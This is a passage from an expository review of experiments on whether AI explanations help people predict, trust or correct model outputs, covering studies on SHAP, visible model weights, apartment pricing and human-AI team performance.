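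In one case where the explanations failed, the model rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive. When "bittersweet" was changed to "teary" and two other words were also changed, the rating became negative. Anchor's rule was that sentences containing "bittersweet" get a positive rating, which doesn't help once the word is gone. LIME gave the changed words tiny weights, so a reader would expect the output to stay the same. Only seven of 13 responses were correct. The students needed to know what the positive rating depended on, and neither explanation showed this.

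Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. The composite explanations got some of the highest ratings without clearly improving predictions. For film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated that an increase in rating from 4 to 5 out of 7 was associated with a change in students' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A developer who asks users to rate an explanation will therefore learn very little about whether it helps them predict the model's outputs.

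### Feeling that one understands

People tend to think they understand things like bicycles, tides and crossbows until they have to explain them, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people reading SHAP explanations. Participants acted as private lenders and saw a table of loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Red and blue shading showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the estimate.

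The 107 people who took part online rated their understanding of the model five times, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing the estimates alone | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After describing the model in writing | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

Participants answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After learning this, they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations. Nobody took the test without explanations, so the study can't show how much they learned from SHAP. It does show that feeling they had learned something was a poor guide to how well they could predict the model.

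Another 40 people took part by video call with a researcher. They spent 9.8 minutes on the explanations, compared with 3.8 minutes for the online participants, and their ratings of their own understanding fell from 4.60 to 3.95 as soon as they had to describe the model in writing. They then got 2.85 questions right on average. The extra effort seems to have made them more realistic about how well they understood the model, but it improved their understanding only slightly.

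### A visible formula and a strange apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether knowing how a model works helps people notice when it is wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some people saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and nearly always the same predictions, so almost the only difference was how the model was presented.

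People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting their model's output (simulatability). But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs, although following it more closely would have improved their decisions.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. To exploit this, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. People who could see the model's weights could have worked out why, yet they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see them. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices a tenth as high. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights didn't clearly change how far people moved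 from the model's prediction, but it did make their estimates less accurate. The evidence that seeing the weights does harm comes from these two apartments, and it is stronger for the invented one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were so occupied with the numbers that they overlooked how odd the apartment was. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out unusual apartments, and seeing the weights put them at almost no disadvantage. Too much information would also explain why, in the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments.

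### Accepting right and wrong advice

A system that gives advice should encourage appropriate reliance, which means that people accept its output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Many studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the AI, and using the AI alone would be more accurate still.

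The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. They got recommendations from an AI, again called Marvin, and most also saw explanations. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and had about 100 in each version of each task.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and Marvin 84%. People who saw Marvin's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. When Marvin also highlighted the words that had influenced it, they reached 88%. The explanations made no significant difference on this task or the other two.

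For beer reviews and logic questions, that average combines two opposite effects. Explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when Marvin was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Marvin was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong about eight. If the highlights had made people 5 percentage points more likely to accept each recommendation, they would have gained 2.1 correct answers and lost 0.4. Overall accuracy stays level only if acceptance rises about five times as much on the wrong recommendations as on the right ones. This is possible because people probably accepted most of the right ones already, which left less room for an increase.

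The logic questions are the closest to what chatbot users face. No software of the time could write good explanations for them, so one of the researchers wrote them from a test-preparation book, making up a supporting argument for each wrong answer because the book explained only the correct ones. When Marvin was wrong, participants read a competent argument for a wrong answer, and that argument had nothing to do with how Marvin had chosen the answer. Language models can now produce such arguments for almost any answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations raise people's confidence but not their accuracy, which suggests that the problem persists.

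Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever Marvin's confidence was low. People agreed with Marvin less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Once they doubted Marvin's advice, they had to solve the problem themselves, and the explanation may not have helped them do that. In the beer task, 70% of participants who saw the best explanations, with highlights chosen by a person, called Marvin's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

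The book reviews were an exception. When Marvin misjudged one, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only Marvin's confidence. Most people working alone got these reviews right, so the mistakes were probably obvious, and participants may have learned to ignore Marvin.

### When people and AI work together

Reviews of the wider literature suggest that this problem extends well beyond explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, by about a quarter of the standard deviation of individual scores (Hedges' g = −0.23).

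The average depends heavily on which partner is better, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes in summarizing the same analysis. The combination gained 0.46 where people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. But compared with people working alone, the combination gained 0.64, so a study that makes only this comparison will nearly always find that the AI helped.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a version of this review that updates itself as new studies appear. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers and found that people working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of the two alone. That shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. If AI systems keep improving, people's corrections will do harm on average in more tasks.

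These figures include studies with and without explanations, so they don't measure what explanations add, but they do show how much an explanation would have to achieve. Where the AI is better than people, an explanation has to stop them from overruling good advice and still help them catch the AI's few errors. Bansal and colleagues' participants found it hard to do both, even with an AI no better than themselves.

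### Specialists and other readers

*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur and colleagues, found that many data scientists misread the charts from two popular tools, SHAP and software for building additive models, and trusted the tools too much, even though they knew how models work. Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then watched 11 try to find such problems with the tools, and surveyed another 197. According to Chromik and colleagues, who drew on this work in designing their own study, the data scientists took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find faults in the data or the model.

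Additive models are among the readable models Rudin recommends, and their chart for each feature shows exactly what the model does. SHAP's simplifications were therefore only part of these experts' difficulty. This suggests that people can need help even with a readable model, though experts who misread an accurate chart can at least learn to read it better.

Readers without this training also differ from each other. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) tested the theory of gist and exact detail that Broniatowski applies to explanations. People who did better on tests of arithmetic and on trick questions found it easier to understand what a system's output meant, but were no better able to say how the system had produced it. People who already used machine-learning tools felt that the systems helped them discover more, but this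 didn't necessarily lead to meaningful insights. The analysis covered only 38 of the 86 people recruited and relied on self-reports, which the loan experiment gives good reason to doubt.

### Whether better-matched explanations would work

A defender of explanations could argue that they fail only when they are poorly suited to the task. Highlighting words in a beer review tells people little because they can read the review themselves. The music lesson worked because it covered the controls people were about to use.

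For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with information from an AI system. The doctors imagined a system that recommended drug doses, and the teachers one that placed students in computer science courses. The participants named 12 kinds of information and 60 actions, which included opening a patient's record, calling a pharmacist and talking to a family. One doctor wanted to see which variables the model had used, but when asked what this would lead to, could only suggest trusting the application more. An explanation that only increases trust will do so whether the advice is right or wrong.

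The apartment experiments are harder to reconcile with the reply. The visible weights were completely faithful, the simpler version had only two of them, and one of them directly caused the mistake. It is hard to think of a better match, but people who saw the weights still corrected the mistake less. The same weights did help people predict the model's output. An explanation can therefore help with one purpose and hinder another, even for the same person looking at the same apartment.

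Researchers also can't test the claim that explanations fail "only" when badly matched if they identify the mismatch after each failure. Mansi and colleagues propose that developers say in advance what each piece of information should lead users to do. If users don't do it, the explanation has failed by its developers' own standard.

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Predicting a model's output is a proxy task, a stand-in for the decisions people make with the model. It is a sensible test for someone who wants to know what a bank's model will do, but a poor test for a doctor deciding whether to believe an alert. In the apartment study, the people who were best at predicting the model were no better at using it.

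Short exposure to explanations matters too. Hase and Bansal's students couldn't look back at the 16 explained cases while predicting new ones, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. This may be why prototypes seemed to help only when students could see them next to the case they were predicting. But longer exposure has not reliably helped. People's understanding did not improve over five days with the music recommender, although they had no explanations during that time. Tullio and colleagues' small six-week study included explanations, which made no clear difference.

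### Practice, warnings and thinking first

Practice with feedback may teach people more than explanations do. Hase and Bansal's students studied only 16 cases with the model's outputs, then correctly predicted about 70% of its outputs for new cases before seeing any explanations. The best explanation method raised their accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, a gain that could have been due to chance. Some of the initial 70% must have come from what the students already expected of such a model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 16 cases taught them.

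Feedback has to be about what people need to learn. The music listeners together heard thousands of songs, but nobody told them whether their answers about the recommender were right. Those without the extra lesson became more confident without understanding the recommender better. A single set of test results made the lenders more modest. People learn slowly even from good feedback when errors are rare.

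A description of where the system fails could be much quicker. A single sentence could have told players of the assembly-line game which objects Marvin got wrong. Among these experiments, the note about unusual apartments comes closest to testing this, and it worked. It drew attention to the cases that needed a second look, without explaining the model. But the researchers knew which apartments were strange because they had chosen them. Developers can write such a note only for errors they have found and can describe, which excludes many errors of the best language models.

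People may also notice more if they think about a case before seeing the advice. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 people to estimate all the prices themselves before they learned that there was a model. Those who then saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than people in the first two experiments had. The researchers suggest that people noticed the odd apartments because they had looked at them before the numbers could distract them. But the experiments also differed in other ways. In the third, for instance, the odd apartments didn't always come last, and people practised on three apartments instead of ten.

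Making an estimate first takes time, and a hospital may have bought its software to save time. Estimating also requires some knowledge of the subject. Almost anyone can see that three bathrooms are too many for one bedroom, but a patient's own estimate of their sepsis risk would not be a useful check on the software's figure.
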